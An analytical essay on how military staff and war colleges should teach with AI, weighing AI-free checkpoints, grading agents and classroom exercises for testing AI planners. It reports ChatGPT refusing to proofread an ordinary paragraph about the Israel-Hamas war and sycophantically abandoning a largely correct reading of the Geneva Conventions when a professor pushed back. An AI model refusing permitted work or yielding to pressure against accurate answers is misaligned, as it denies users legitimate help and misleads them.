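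These accounts are good evidence that officers can learn to do a lot with AI after very little instruction. Lacey also saw how quickly students could produce presentations and papers. He says students increasingly use AI to check his claims about cause and effect during class, which annoys him and makes him prepare more carefully. These students are clearly willing to question their professor, but it is less clear whether they would also question the AI's corrections.

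The evidence that the students' thinking improved is their own testimony. One "wholeheartedly" believed AI improved critical thinking, and another called it a "cognitive multiplier". They were writing to Lacey, their professor and a well-known AI enthusiast, for an article he was preparing, and he chose which replies to quote. They may be right, and one did warn against using AI as "the easy button". But Lacey did not compare them with another class, or test whether their reasoning had improved when they worked without AI or whether they could find an error in its work.

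Lacey also concludes that nobody is surrendering judgment to AI, because every student knows it makes mistakes. But the officer at the Army War College who defended Donovan's failing plan presumably knew that too.

Evidence from another school at Marine Corps University, the Expeditionary Warfare School for captains and other junior officers, partly supports Lacey and partly supports his critics. In *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*, Aich describes an elective she helped lead there, in which 23 students, about a tenth of the class, volunteered to build planning tools with commercial AI. Thirteen finished, each working between 10 and 80 hours on their own time. One of their tools cut the time needed to draw command-and-control diagrams from hours to 20 or 30 minutes. Planning teams that previously had time to show the commander one arrangement could now compare several, which is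 the kind of gain Lacey predicts.

But Aich also saw that students who were weak at planning often missed bad output, while stronger planners quickly caught invented facts and faulty assumptions. All of them had learned the Marine Corps Planning Process by hand before the elective began. Her evidence is a teacher's observation of a small group of volunteers, and she reports no test scores. Still, she wanted the project to succeed, so she had little reason to invent this problem. Her observations suggest that the time AI saves is most valuable to officers who already know how to plan.

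### Jensen's battle labs

Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting, wants students to improve the military's AI as well as use it. The idea grew out of trials at the university in the 2023–24 academic year, which he describes in *The classroom is a battle lab* (Jensen, 2024). Students and faculty built AI assistants from military history, theory and doctrine, then used them to write future scenarios and statements of commander's intent. Some experiments failed, but Jensen thought even these were useful because officers learned how bureaucracy gets in the way of new technology.

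In *Building a New Brain*, Jensen (2025) proposed reorganizing the colleges around this work. Classes would spend less time on general reflections about history and theory and more on current operational problems. The best student plans would be used to train military AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Jensen also wanted officers "able to think critically and challenge what algorithms produce". The schools would be smaller and more selective, and some students would fail.

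CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education*, also by Jensen, explains how this would work in the Army. Schools would record students' courses of action, their reasons for choosing them, and their corrections to AI-written plans. Staff would label this material by doctrinal category, and evaluations would identify the better students' work. Jensen complains that commercial models' training data contains more about the Kardashian family than about the corps commanders of the Second World War.

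Officers would get regular practice at judging machine plans, which the Fort Leavenworth courses mostly lack. Whether the models would improve is less certain. No enemy tests a classroom plan, so the ratings would come from instructors and other students, and the AI would learn what the college approves of. If the college is wrong about how the next war will go, the error could spread to every headquarters that uses the model. Jensen's plan also conflicts with how Lacey teaches. A school that wants to teach AI how its best officers think needs to know which thinking was their own, which would be hard to tell if AI had drafted most of the plans.

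Lacey supports the project but objects that students need an education before they can do useful research. He argues that a year spent on narrow problems would leave no time for the broad knowledge they will need later. His solution is the two hours of AI teaching each morning, which would save enough time only if AI teaches as effectively as he claims. Both men also mistakenly cite the White House's recommendation about "senior military colleges" as covering the war colleges.

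Jensen has since answered part of the objection in *The Classroom Is a Battle Lab*, an August 2026 article in the *Marine Corps Gazette*. Jensen's plan requires students to have enough analytical grounding before they enter a battle lab. They would learn methods and play short map exercises early in the year, work on longer problems in the middle, and help real headquarters with planning near the end. When they built AI agents, they would have to check the sources, learn how the agents fail and decide where a person should review the output. Reading, discussion and writing would remain, and the main measure of success would be what students learned rather than whether the headquarters liked the result. The plan is more cautious than the one from 2025 and demands more of the faculty, who would need months to prepare each large problem.

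### The reforms at Quantico

Marine Corps University has adopted some of this. Its president, Brigadier General Matthew Tracy, described the changes with Jensen in *The Next School of War* in August 2026 (Tracy and Jensen, 2026). The biggest change is the use of classified material. The Command and Staff College led a pilot course on combining land, sea, air, space and cyber operations, taught partly at the top-secret level. Students worked with real capabilities and threats, and historians on the faculty went to "space camp" to learn how orbits work. Tracy and Jensen want a graduating major to be able to help run a joint task force, and a graduating lieutenant colonel to coordinate several.

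These reforms give AI a smaller role than Lacey would. Each school may experiment in its own way. The university plans to teach classes on how models work and which problems they can and cannot solve, and to extend battle labs to all its degree-granting schools. Tactics, theory, history and ethics stay in the curriculum, although in October *School of War or School of Battle?* (Ferguson and Rogers, 2026) reopened the argument about history. Tracy and Jensen want to retrain civilian professors, while Lacey expects to need fewer of them.

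They say it is too early to judge the results. Their students seemed better than earlier classes at explaining how the parts of a campaign fit together, but the real measure, they say, will be commanders' reports on the graduates. Even good reports would be weak evidence that AI helped, because the university changed the subject matter, the level of secrecy and the faculty's training at the same time.

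### Grading before combat

Anthony Joyce, who helped run the Fort Leavenworth wargame, thinks faculty should be the first to practice with AI. In *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, May 2026), he notes that the military is preparing to let AI advise commanders on whom to strike while some instructors hesitate to let it advise them on grading essays. In both tasks, as he sees it, the machine applies criteria to a case and recommends an answer, and a person decides. He asks why anyone would expect AI to improve human judgment in battle if it doesn't improve judgment about essays. An instructor could question hundreds of recommended grades without putting anyone in danger.

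Joyce's college built a grading agent called Athena and had it grade 50 exams that faculty had already marked, without showing it the faculty's grades. Athena came within five percentage points of the faculty's grade on 42 of the exams (84 percent). The average gap was 2.6 points, and the standard deviation of the differences was 3.7. Athena also found contradictory instructions in some of the college's exam questions and grading guides, which confirmed students' complaints.

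The agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much the faculty's grades varied. If they followed a bell curve around 88 with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, about two thirds of them would fall between 84 and 92, and a program that gave every exam an 88 without reading it would come within five points about 82 percent of the time. If the grades were much more spread out, Athena did well. Joyce doesn't report the spread or how closely two instructors agree when they mark the same exam. Similarly, in Lacey's own trial, an AI tool gave 30 old papers exactly the grades he had given, but he doesn't say whether most of them had received the same grade.

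Joyce then had Athena imitate 50 instructors of five types, including strict and lenient ones, and ran it on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic to get 100 opinions. He wants officers to learn to look at where the opinions differ and ask why. That is a good habit, but the instructions to be strict or lenient created some of the differences, so the spread is a poor measure of uncertainty. Fifty imitated instructors running on one model can also share a blind spot, so adding a second company's model is a better check than adding another fifty instructors to the first.

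Joyce mainly wants to train the person who makes the decision, but his test measured how well the machine matched that person. The test doesn't show whether instructors notice when Athena is wrong. As he says, a failure at grading would serve as a warning and do little harm, but a success would be weak evidence about combat, where the enemy is trying to mislead both the machine and the officer using it.

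### If students will use it anyway

Lacey's argument that AI use is inevitable is largely right about work that students do at home. In *Change or Just Cheating?*, Devine and Graham (2026), an Army instructor and a recent graduate of the Army's schools, say officers are using AI to write essays and even theses despite the rules, and that several admitted it when asked. Some students said they had spent more time fooling AI detectors than writing anything original. Devine and Graham concede that there is little hard evidence, because such cheating is difficult to prove.

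They make an exception, though, for controlled settings such as proctored exam rooms, because a school can have officers put away their laptops and phones for three hours even if it can't police their AI use at home. Lacey himself relies on such a setting when he gives oral exams. The reforms at Quantico will also put more of the curriculum in secure rooms, where students cannot bring their own devices and can use only the AI the university provides.

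Lacey has a strong case against bans that schools can't enforce. Such bans put honest students at a disadvantage and accustom officers to signing pledges that their classmates ignore. A college could reasonably stop grading take-home essays as if students had written them alone. But the fact that students will use AI at home doesn't show that using it everywhere helps them learn. To show that, Lacey needs his separate claim that AI improves students' thinking, and his evidence for it is mostly the students' own opinion.

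If officers will use AI throughout their careers whatever a college does, they will get plenty of practice with it elsewhere. They may have few other chances to plan a campaign without it while an experienced teacher watches. Lacey could fairly answer that most of the use he found was rudimentary and that officers need good teaching to get beyond it. That is a reason to teach AI well, but not a reason to allow it in every exercise.

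## The case for mastering the fundamentals without AI

Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University who used to teach at the Army War College, agrees with Lacey that students will use AI and that schools can't stop them. He calls himself a technophile, but he thinks he and Lacey get good results from AI because they bring decades of knowledge to it, and he worries that students who take shortcuts will never acquire that knowledge. He therefore proposes a "middle way" in which students learn to use AI but also have to show they can read, write, research and reason without it.

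### Three principles

The middle way starts with teaching officers that AI is fallible, and Woessner would set aside class time for this, using cases such as the lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. He also wants students to practice questioning AI answers in ordinary seminars. When someone brings an AI answer into a debate, the instructor would ask what facts it left out, whether it was fair to both sides, what values underlie it, and whether another company's model describes the dispute differently.

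His reasoning comes from his research on political bias in universities. He argues that most students don't adopt the views of left-leaning professors, partly because they can tell when a professor has an agenda. A chatbot that politely sets out both sides doesn't give them that warning.

Woessner wants instructors to praise students who find flaws in an AI's analysis. He doesn't mention praising a student who checks an answer and rightly accepts it. Over a year, that could teach officers to find fault with everything. He hopes they will come to treat AI skeptically by reflex, but they can't tell a good plan from a bad one by reflex.

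Woessner's second principle is that officers should recognize what he calls the programmer's invisible hand. He argues that most important questions involve value judgments, and that a model's answers reflect its designers' choices. He would have students put trolley problems to several AI systems. In these thought experiments, a runaway trolley will kill one group unless someone diverts it toward another. In one of his versions, the choice is between five lobsters and a cat. Since there is no right answer, students can concentrate on the systems' choices and justifications.

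He reports that ChatGPT sets out competing views on the American atomic bombing of Japan but flatly condemns a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine. It also refused to proofread a paragraph of his article that mentioned Israel's war with Hamas. The refusal probably came from a deliberate rule, but the different treatment of the two nuclear strikes may not have. Developers train a model on text rather than writing its opinions line by line, and in that text people have argued about Hiroshima for eighty years, while hardly anyone defends a nuclear attack on Ukraine. A student who assumes that a programmer chose every slant may miss the unintended ones.

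An AI planner that ranks a division's options by speed, losses and fuel must weight each factor. If the staff doesn't set the weights, they will come from the model's training.

The third principle is to hold AI-free checkpoints throughout the year. Woessner suggests oral exams, multiple-choice tests, handwritten exams and class discussions. He doesn't want to rely on one exam at the end because it gives students too little feedback. Students could use AI between checkpoints, but a student who expects to face a board of professors without a laptop has a good reason to do the reading. Woessner took part in such exams at the Army War College, where most students passed but some failed.

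These tests would show whether an officer knows the terms and can apply a theory, but they would show less about planning, which a staff does together from hundreds of pages of material. In a test closer to real planning, a small group would get an order, its annexes and a paper map, and have until the end of the day to produce a mission analysis. A group that missed the bridge would find out before it used an AI planner.

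### The calculator and the plan

Woessner compares his approach to the way schools teach arithmetic, which children still learn by hand before they use a calculator. When he taught statistics at Pennsylvania State University, his students worked out regressions with a simple calculator and a sheet of equations. He says this made them better at using statistical software.

A simple regression fits a straight line to data. Suppose the points are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), so the average x is 2 and the average y is 4. To find the slope, a student multiplies each point's difference from the average x by its difference from the average y and adds the results, which gives 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. She then divides by the sum of the squared x differences, 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and gets a slope of 2.5. Anyone who knows the formula can show that a program reporting a slope of 3 is wrong.

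A staff can check some parts of a plan by calculation, as with the regression, such as whether its trucks carry enough fuel for the coast road. But no formula gives the right way to take a port. Two good staffs could choose different routes, and even the outcome might not show which was right, because a sound plan can fail through bad luck. To check such choices, an officer has to redo some of the thinking, including which tasks the order implies and how the enemy would respond to an advance along the coast.

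This difference makes Woessner's conclusion more persuasive, because officers need good judgment of their own if no rule can expose a bad plan. Aich saw stronger planners at Quantico catch errors that weaker ones missed.

Woessner writes that students are ready for AI once they have some mastery of the basics. Children finish learning long division, but officers develop judgment about campaigns throughout their careers, so it is hard to say when a major is ready. His own statistics course raises the same problem. A regression can be arithmetically perfect and still mislead because the analyst left out an important variable. Calculating slopes by hand doesn't teach students to notice such omissions. They might learn to by criticizing many analyses, some of which AI could generate.

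### Deference in the seminar room

Woessner's main evidence that officers are vulnerable comes from his time at the Army War College, where he saw students readily question their classmates but show "a strange type of deference" to AI on controversial issues. The AI rarely gave a definite answer, but its framing of the debate steered students toward one.

This is a teacher's recollection, without numbers or a comparison. Woessner calls the vulnerability "initial", so it may have faded as students got used to the tools. Because the questions were controversial, it is also hard to know whether the answers students accepted were bad or reasonable. The students may have been following seminar custom, where they are supposed to argue with one another and nobody has to defend what a chatbot wrote.

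Still, Woessner is an experienced teacher, and the officer who defended Donovan's plan at the same college behaved in a similar way. The observation deserves a test, which would be easy to run. An instructor could give several seminars the same argument, credit it to a classmate in half of them and to an AI in the rest, and count how often students challenge it. Other writers have already started to rely on the observation. Devine and Graham cite it as identifying a "cognitive vulnerability" and list it among the root causes of the schools' difficulties with AI.

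### What the Geneva Conventions require

Woessner's most detailed example of an AI error is probably not an error. In a discussion of the atomic bombing of Japan, ChatGPT told him that the Geneva Convention obliged the United States to protect civilians no matter how the enemy behaved. He asked whether this would hold even if the enemy ignored the convention and murdered millions, and ChatGPT said yes.

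Woessner thought the text contradicted this. He cited Article 2, which he reads as requiring new parties to accept and apply the convention before they enjoy its protections, and Article 4, which excludes nationals of a state that the convention doesn't bind. After a long argument, ChatGPT conceded that gross violations affect the other side's obligations. Woessner felt that it could then discuss the bombing more intelligently.

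ChatGPT's first answer was right on the main point. In Article 1, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the parties undertake to respect the conventions "in all circumstances". The phrase about accepting and applying comes from common Article 2 and concerns states that have not joined. Parties at war with such a state must observe the convention toward it if it accepts and applies the rules. The phrase does not release a party from its duties when another party breaks them.

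The International Committee of the Red Cross, which publishes the best-known commentary on the conventions, holds that these duties don't depend on reciprocity. The general law of treaties supports this view. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, except for rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which covers civilians, also forbids reprisals against the people it protects. ChatGPT's position is the standard reading, though Woessner attributes it to "some legal scholars".

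He has a point that the treaty itself doesn't protect the nationals of a state that is outside the conventions and refuses to apply their rules, so ChatGPT went too far when it called the duties universal. But almost every state has now joined, and customary law binds those that haven't. In his account, neither he nor ChatGPT raised the more basic problem that the convention they were arguing about dates from 1949, four years after the bombing. The Geneva Conventions in force in 1945 protected wounded soldiers and prisoners of war but gave no general protection to civilians under bombardment.

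A skeptical, well-educated professor argued a language model out of a mostly correct answer and took its agreement as progress. Language models' sycophancy makes this an easy mistake. A model that changes its answer when challenged may be correcting an error or just agreeing with the user, and the user can't tell which from the conversation. In a headquarters, an officer who made the same mistake and came away believing that enemy atrocities cancel her own side's duties could approve a war crime.

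The episode doesn't refute Woessner's case for fundamentals, since someone who knew treaty law would have seen that ChatGPT was right. But it suggests that general education and a skeptical attitude aren't enough. Woessner had decades of experience as a political scientist, but the question was a legal one. No officer can master every subject that a campaign plan touches, so officers also need the habit of opening the treaty or asking the command's legal adviser, which would have settled the question faster than arguing with ChatGPT.

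### Students of forty

Lacey dismissed these worries as applying to schoolchildren, not to officers of about 40. His stronger point, in Small Wars Journal, was that almost all war college students have worked without AI for their entire careers. A lieutenant colonel with 20 years of service has already written orders and planned operations by hand, so she may gain little from another year of it.

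Woessner (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, answered that he wanted to point out where students are vulnerable and how schools could manage this across the curriculum, not to prescribe how particular courses should use AI. He wrote that faculty must make sure AI doesn't replace students' progress in reading, writing and critical thinking.

Lacey treats reading and writing as skills that adults already have, while Woessner expects them to keep improving. Woessner's view is better supported, since the long hours that Lacey's colleague spent teaching writing suggest that some officers still had a lot to learn. In a passage that Devine and Graham quote, Woessner also argues that only humans can teach students to evaluate strategic problems independently. He may be right, but neither he nor Lacey has tested this. The Harvard experiment that Lacey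 cites in favor of AI tutors was in physics, where students can check an answer against a rule.

Lacey's point about careers spent without AI will also become less true each year. Hoffman (2026), in *AI and Critical Thinking*, worries less about today's students than about undergraduates who use AI heavily and may enter the armed forces with "flabby thinking". An officer who graduated from university in 2026 had ChatGPT for nearly all of her studies. When she reaches staff college in about 2039, it may be the first place where anyone makes her write a long paper without AI. She will reach war college in about 2046.

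Hoffman cites early studies suggesting that AI use reduces critical thinking, but says more research is needed. His definition of critical thinking is broader than Lacey's. Besides questioning assumptions, it includes awareness of one's own biases and openness to new ideas, which extensive knowledge doesn't guarantee. But he also expects AI to help commanders a great deal if officers are properly educated and the tools are thoroughly vetted. Commanders could use models to flag assumptions that no longer hold, or to challenge groupthink in a headquarters where everyone has had a similar career and defers to rank.

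In an article for the Modern War Institute, Amanda Collazzo, an Air Force major who flies drones, points out that AI may be unavailable or compromised in war. She argues that schools should restrict it so that leaders learn to work through complex problems themselves. Her reason for unaided practice applies at any age, and it supports rehearsing the loss of AI, which might take only a few exercises a year. Those exercises would have to be harsher than a ban on chatbots, because a headquarters that lost its network would also lose its shared maps, messages and supply figures.

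### Hours taken from history and strategy

Ferguson and Rogers are more concerned about time. They were responding to proposals for more technical teaching, including Tracy and Jensen's. They argue that if students' total hours stay the same, more time on the technical side of war means less on its enduring nature and on strategy.

Ferguson and Rogers cite Jan Bloch, a military analyst who declared in 1901 that new weapons had made the study of history useless, as a cautionary example. Bloch correctly predicted that modern firepower and trenches would make decisive battles impossible, largely because he had studied the American Civil War. But he also believed that states would give up war because it was no longer profitable, and that no proud nation could bear the cost of a modern war for more than a few months. Ferguson and Rogers think that armies that followed his advice might have been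 readier for the battles of 1914 but even less ready for the war that followed. They accept that AI and drones may justify changes in how schools teach tactics and campaigns, as long as schools don't cut the hours spent on broader subjects.

The argument applies more to teaching about AI than to teaching with it. A 48-hour course on language models takes 48 hours from other subjects, but running an existing wargame with AI need not take any, and Lacey expects AI to save time overall. The subjects at risk also vary by school. International relations makes up about a quarter of the curriculum at the Navy's staff college, according to Wadle and Venable, but only a small part at the Army's, so new AI lessons at Fort Leavenworth would be more likely to displace history or planning practice. Hegseth's November directive calls for more AI and more military history, so something else will probably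 have to shrink. AI-free checkpoints also take time, and Ferguson and Rogers could reasonably ask where Woessner would find it.

### Whose way of planning

Mastering the fundamentals of planning may also mean mastering only one way to plan. *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sookermany and Slensvik, 2026), by two teachers at Norway's staff college, describes several traditions. In the Anglo-American one, planners look for the enemy's center of gravity, roughly the main source of its strength, and analyze what it depends on to find the decisive point to attack. In the German tradition, commanders create the decisive point by recognizing an opportunity and concentrating their forces there, since they can't find it by analysis beforehand. Soviet planners aimed to wear down the enemy's whole system through sustained pressure in depth.

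AI is good at finding patterns and mapping networks, so it suits the Anglo-American tradition best. Sookermany and Slensvik argue that it will amplify whichever tradition a staff already uses to plan, and that officers will practice the others less. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, similarly worry that shared models will reduce the variety of viewpoints that lets people notice what the models miss. They add that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that deferring to machines erodes it.

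The Norwegian instructors have seen something like this narrowing in planning exercises. Student teams that followed the standard procedure often settled quickly on similar plans. In several exercises, teams that spent longer asking what sustained the enemy, or how its leaders understood risk, reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. Sookermany and Slensvik give no numbers and don't compare teams with and without AI. Their exercises suggest that templates narrow thinking, but it is still a prediction that AI will make this worse.

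It doesn't clearly support Woessner's position either. Students who learned the standard template by hand and passed an AI-free exam on it would have mastered the habit that worries the Norwegians. AI might help, as Hoffman hopes. An officer could ask a language model how a Soviet planner would have attacked the port and get a useful answer in a minute. But she would first have to know that the Soviets planned differently, which she would most likely have learned in a history class.

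### The price

Woessner doesn't say how much of a course should be free of AI. His calculator analogy suggests that students should master the basics before they use the technology, and Lacey read him that way. But his checkpoints would run alongside normal AI use. In a ten-month course, students could lose months of practice with the tools if they had to master the basics first, but perhaps only a few days with checkpoints.

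Checkpoints also take faculty time. Devine and Graham object that oral exams are time-intensive and hard to scale. If three instructors examined each of the Army War College's 400 students for an hour, one round would take 1,200 instructor-hours, and four rounds a year would take 4,800. Marking handwritten exams would take about 200 hours a round, at half an hour each. Devine and Graham suggest having small groups brief an instructor who plays a senior leader. With four students to a group and an hour for each briefing, a round would take only 100 hours, but a weak student could rely on the others without the instructor noticing.

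The effect on practice is harder to estimate. Judging by the turn counts from the Fort Leavenworth wargame, students who spend a day wargaming by hand could lose about seven chances to test their plan against an enemy, as well as practice in correcting the agent. But they would have to work out every loss and every enemy move themselves, which may teach them more per turn.

Devine and Graham also complain that Woessner's tests give too little weight to mastering AI. Students tend to work on what their school grades. If all the important exams are AI-free, an officer could pass them and arrive at a division headquarters without ever having corrected an AI planner's work.

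## The case for teaching officers to test the machine

Aaron Blair Wilcox, Chase Metcalf and C. Anthony Pfaff at the Army War College want officers to practice correcting AI planners while still in school. They think officers learn skepticism by using the machine, especially by making it fail in class before anyone depends on it in a headquarters.

None of the three opposes AI. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, compare AI to the tank and the airplane, which some officers underused and others oversold. Armies first tied tanks to infantry advancing at walking pace, while the Italian air marshal Giulio Douhet promised bombers could force a surrender without costly ground battles. Armies learned what both weapons could do by experimenting. Wilcox and Pfaff want military schools to experiment with AI in wargames.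 The Army could also use these wargames to learn what to ask of its suppliers.

### Three wargames with Donovan

Their evidence comes from games played in 2025 with Donovan, Scale AI's planning tool. In late May, the college's Center for Strategic Leadership used it in a weeklong classified game. Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography, and lost track of earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. The faults weren't fixed because the program that paid for the licenses couldn't pay for improvements.

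On July 1, students in a basic course for Army strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that students' proposals had stopped dealing with Taiwan once it dropped out of the news. These students never mentioned Taiwan. Donovan hadn't prompted them to, and the scenario didn't mention it either.

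In the July 18 game, an officer defended a failing plan because "The machine said it was okay." The game concerned the Pacific and was part of a course for officers on the staffs of theater armies, the Army's regional headquarters. After the trouble in May, the organizers discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked for a solution and received the plan, which ignored resource limits. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that the plan anchored the team, meaning the first idea the players saw limited the ones they considered afterwards. They say this delayed the team's corrections and nearly made it lose the game.

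Wilcox and Metcalf call both July exercises "anecdotal and experiential", and they expect user training and better models to change the results. They report no comparison with a team that started from a colleague's plan, although people can anchor on human plans too. Only one officer is on record as deferring to the machine. On July 1, the students moved a long way from Donovan's first recommendation, so seeing a machine's answer early doesn't always anchor a group's thinking.

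The July 18 game suggests that telling officers to wait before they use AI isn't enough. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say whether the team had written its own plan before it turned to Donovan. If it hadn't, the players had nothing to compare with the machine's answer. The players found the mistake by playing the plan out, which is a good reason to wargame a machine's plan before adopting it.

### Whether AI can reason about the unprecedented

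Wilcox and Metcalf draw a much larger conclusion from Taiwan's absence. They argue that generative AI reasons by induction, predicting from what it has seen before, but command requires abduction, which they describe as deciding in the face of the unknown. Wilcox and William Barry had made the same argument in a Modern War Institute article, writing that the algorithms inhibit novel recommendations "by design".

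Much of the criticism is fair to the Donovan of 2025, which ran on the now outdated GPT-4o. But even then, ordinary tools could remedy some of its faults. A planner can use a calculator for arithmetic and mapping software for distances, and Wilcox and Pfaff themselves ask for an assistant that does the calculations.

Taiwan is a poor test of the claim about all such systems, because a crisis over Taiwan is among the most thoroughly discussed possibilities in American strategy. Faculty at the same college had other students plan the island's seizure from the Chinese side, according to War Room's account of the Pacific Strategy game. Donovan failed to raise a familiar possibility that nobody had mentioned, which is closer to missing an implied task than to encountering something unknown. The students missed it too, although they are presumably capable of abduction.

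Wilcox and Metcalf also cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. They take this as a reason to distrust machines that depend on patterns. But if earlier decisions hold no lessons for later ones, twenty years of service wouldn't help a human commander much either.

Results from other AI systems count heavily against the general claim. Philosophers usually define abduction as reasoning from puzzling facts to their best explanation, and medical diagnosis is a standard example. Microsoft AI reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025) that its system, which could ask questions and order tests, solved 85.5 percent of very hard simulated cases. Physicians averaged about 20 percent, though they worked without reference materials.

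AI has also produced new ideas. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and another program scores them. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger set than any previously known. The model couldn't have copied that set from its training text, because nobody had published one so large. By 2026, AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades.

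This doesn't mean a current planner would have raised Taiwan. A computer can check a proof, and a simulated patient has a known diagnosis, but a war plan has no known answer to check it against, and an enemy is trying to mislead the people writing it. Language models may still tend to reuse familiar ideas and stop at a first attempt. That would fit a more modest version of Wilcox and Metcalf's claim, that models often stay within the user's framing of the problem. Officers would still have good reason to learn when models do this.

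### How to break a model in class

Wilcox and Metcalf consider checklists unhelpful while the technology changes so quickly, so they offer principles instead. They say planners should think before they consult AI, break models during their own training, and take responsibility for the resulting plan. Instructors can turn these principles, with some additions from other writers, into a lesson that uses the invented division with ten days to secure a port as its case.

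The students do their own mission analysis and hand it in before anyone opens the AI planner, so that they have an analysis to compare with the machine's. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to treat AI output as a guide to their possible blind spots, and the comparison can show what either the students or the machine missed. A group that overlooked the bridge may find it in the AI's draft, and should learn from that too.

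Next the instructor gives the students plans that contain deliberate errors. One might understate the fuel needed on the coast road, another might put a supply base on the wrong side of a river, and a third might leave out the bridge. Students can catch the fuel error with arithmetic and the misplaced base with a map, but to find the missing bridge they must combine information from two annexes. An instructor who plants only wrong numbers will therefore make checking look easier than it is.

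In *AI Wingman in the Classroom*, Major Matthew Cooper, a Space Force officer studying at Air University's staff college, proposes a related idea. He bases it on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. Under his proposal, the student produces work, the AI criticizes it and sets harder problems, and the instructor has the final say. He recognizes that students might learn to please the AI by using the right key terms, and suggests offline tasks and face-to-face explanations to catch this.

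Most of the pressure in Cooper's classroom falls on the student. He expects graduates to be practiced at judging AI suggestions, but the instructor is the one who corrects the model. Students would get that practice if the roles were reversed, with the AI producing plans and the students sorting good from bad. The image-checking network improves because it sees both real and fake images and is then told which were which. Students would likewise need to see both sound and flawed plans, and to learn afterwards which were sound.

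The sound plans matter because Wilcox and Metcalf say training must demonstrate the model's fragility, which assumes the result before the exercise begins. Suppose a class reviews ten flawed plans and ten sound ones. One group rejects nine flawed plans and one sound one. Another rejects nine flawed plans and eight sound ones. If the instructor counts only the errors found, both groups get the same score. If each group then reviewed 100 recommendations from a planner that is right nine times in ten, at the same rates both would stop nine of the ten bad recommendations, but the first group would reject nine good ones and the second 72. Experiments will have to show which kind of group this teaching produces.

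The students then give the same order to models from several companies. They can check the points where the models disagree, but agreement is harder to interpret. If three models each missed the bridge 30 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss it 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they missed it for the same reason, such as difficulty connecting two annexes, all three could miss it nearly 30 percent of the time. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry about such shared blind spots and call the wider problem "algorithmic monoculture".

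Before they wargame the plan, the students write down what would change their minds. This step comes from a reader who commented on a War Room article and suggested asking which single indicator would most change the staff's assessment. For the port, it might be an engineer's report that the bridge can't carry a loaded truck. If the team had written down a limit on daily fuel use before the July 18 game, they would have had a firmer basis for argument when one member appealed to the machine.

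Finally, a student presents the plan and answers questions about it without the AI planner. Wilcox and Metcalf want the person who briefs a plan to take responsibility for its consequences, and they tell users to stop and work unaided whenever the machine begins to weaken their understanding of the plan. An instructor could ask what the staff would do if the deadline moved up three days, or why it rejected the landing from the sea. Answering that Donovan ranked the landing third would not be enough to pass.

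The faults that students find will soon be out of date because the Pentagon wants to install new models quickly. Jensen's proposal for CSIS would make them outdated even sooner, since it would feed students' red-team critiques into the training of military AI. Instructors would need new errors each year. Remembering how to test a model would therefore help students more than remembering that a 2025 model couldn't calculate a road march.

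### The school that taught officers to doubt their own side

Fort Leavenworth once had a school for this kind of criticism, though it dealt with human plans. Most accounts say the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies opened in 2004, but U.S. Army (2014) gives 2006. It taught red teaming, which *UFMCS Red teaming Update* (2019) describes as an independent capability that trained people provide to a commander. Red teamers look for weak assumptions in their own side's plans and consider how an enemy would see those plans.

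Bryce Hoffman graduated from the school in 2015 and now sells red-team training. In Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020), he writes that the Army founded the school in response to a Pentagon team's conclusion that the military's troubles in Iraq and Afghanistan came partly from its failure to question its own assumptions. He says the Army gave the school a name that would hide its purpose from adversaries.

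The longest course listed by UFMCS lasted 18 weeks and was open to majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. Students covered world cultures and religions, non-Western theory and methods of critical thinking, and spent a week on a practical problem. Hoffman learned techniques including the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and work out why, and "four ways of seeing", in which they consider how each side sees itself and the other. Officers who plan with AI could extend the second technique by asking what the enemy expects an American AI planner to recommend.

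The Army withdrew the school's $2.5 million budget from October 1, 2021. Hoffman blamed the Trump administration's dislike of dissent and the cost of its border wall. Coffee or Die Magazine linked the decision to the Army's shift from counterinsurgency toward a possible war with Russia or China, which had also led it to close its Asymmetric Warfare Group. Garri Hendell's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*, in The Forge, gives a similar explanation and adds that peacetime units, busy with well-defined training tasks, had little use for red teams. This explanation seems stronger than Hoffman's, since support for red teaming kept shrinking under later administrations. In September 2025 the Army removed the dedicated red-team posts from its divisions.

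In *Maximize Your Returns* (2026), Lex Oren, an Army Reserve lieutenant colonel, argues for bringing back the Army's red-team school. He reports that conventional officers now receive no red-team training in their professional education, although Army doctrine still calls for staffs to use red teams. When he searched the Army's personnel structure in September 2024, he found 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve.

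His case for the school's effectiveness is weaker. His two main success stories, the deception before the Normandy landings in 1944 and the American invasion of Panama in 1989, both predate the school, and he offers no measurements of how its graduates planned. He also doubts that AI could do a red team's job, citing a Marine Corps trial in which ChatGPT's moves didn't form a coherent strategy. The account of that trial appeared in July 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

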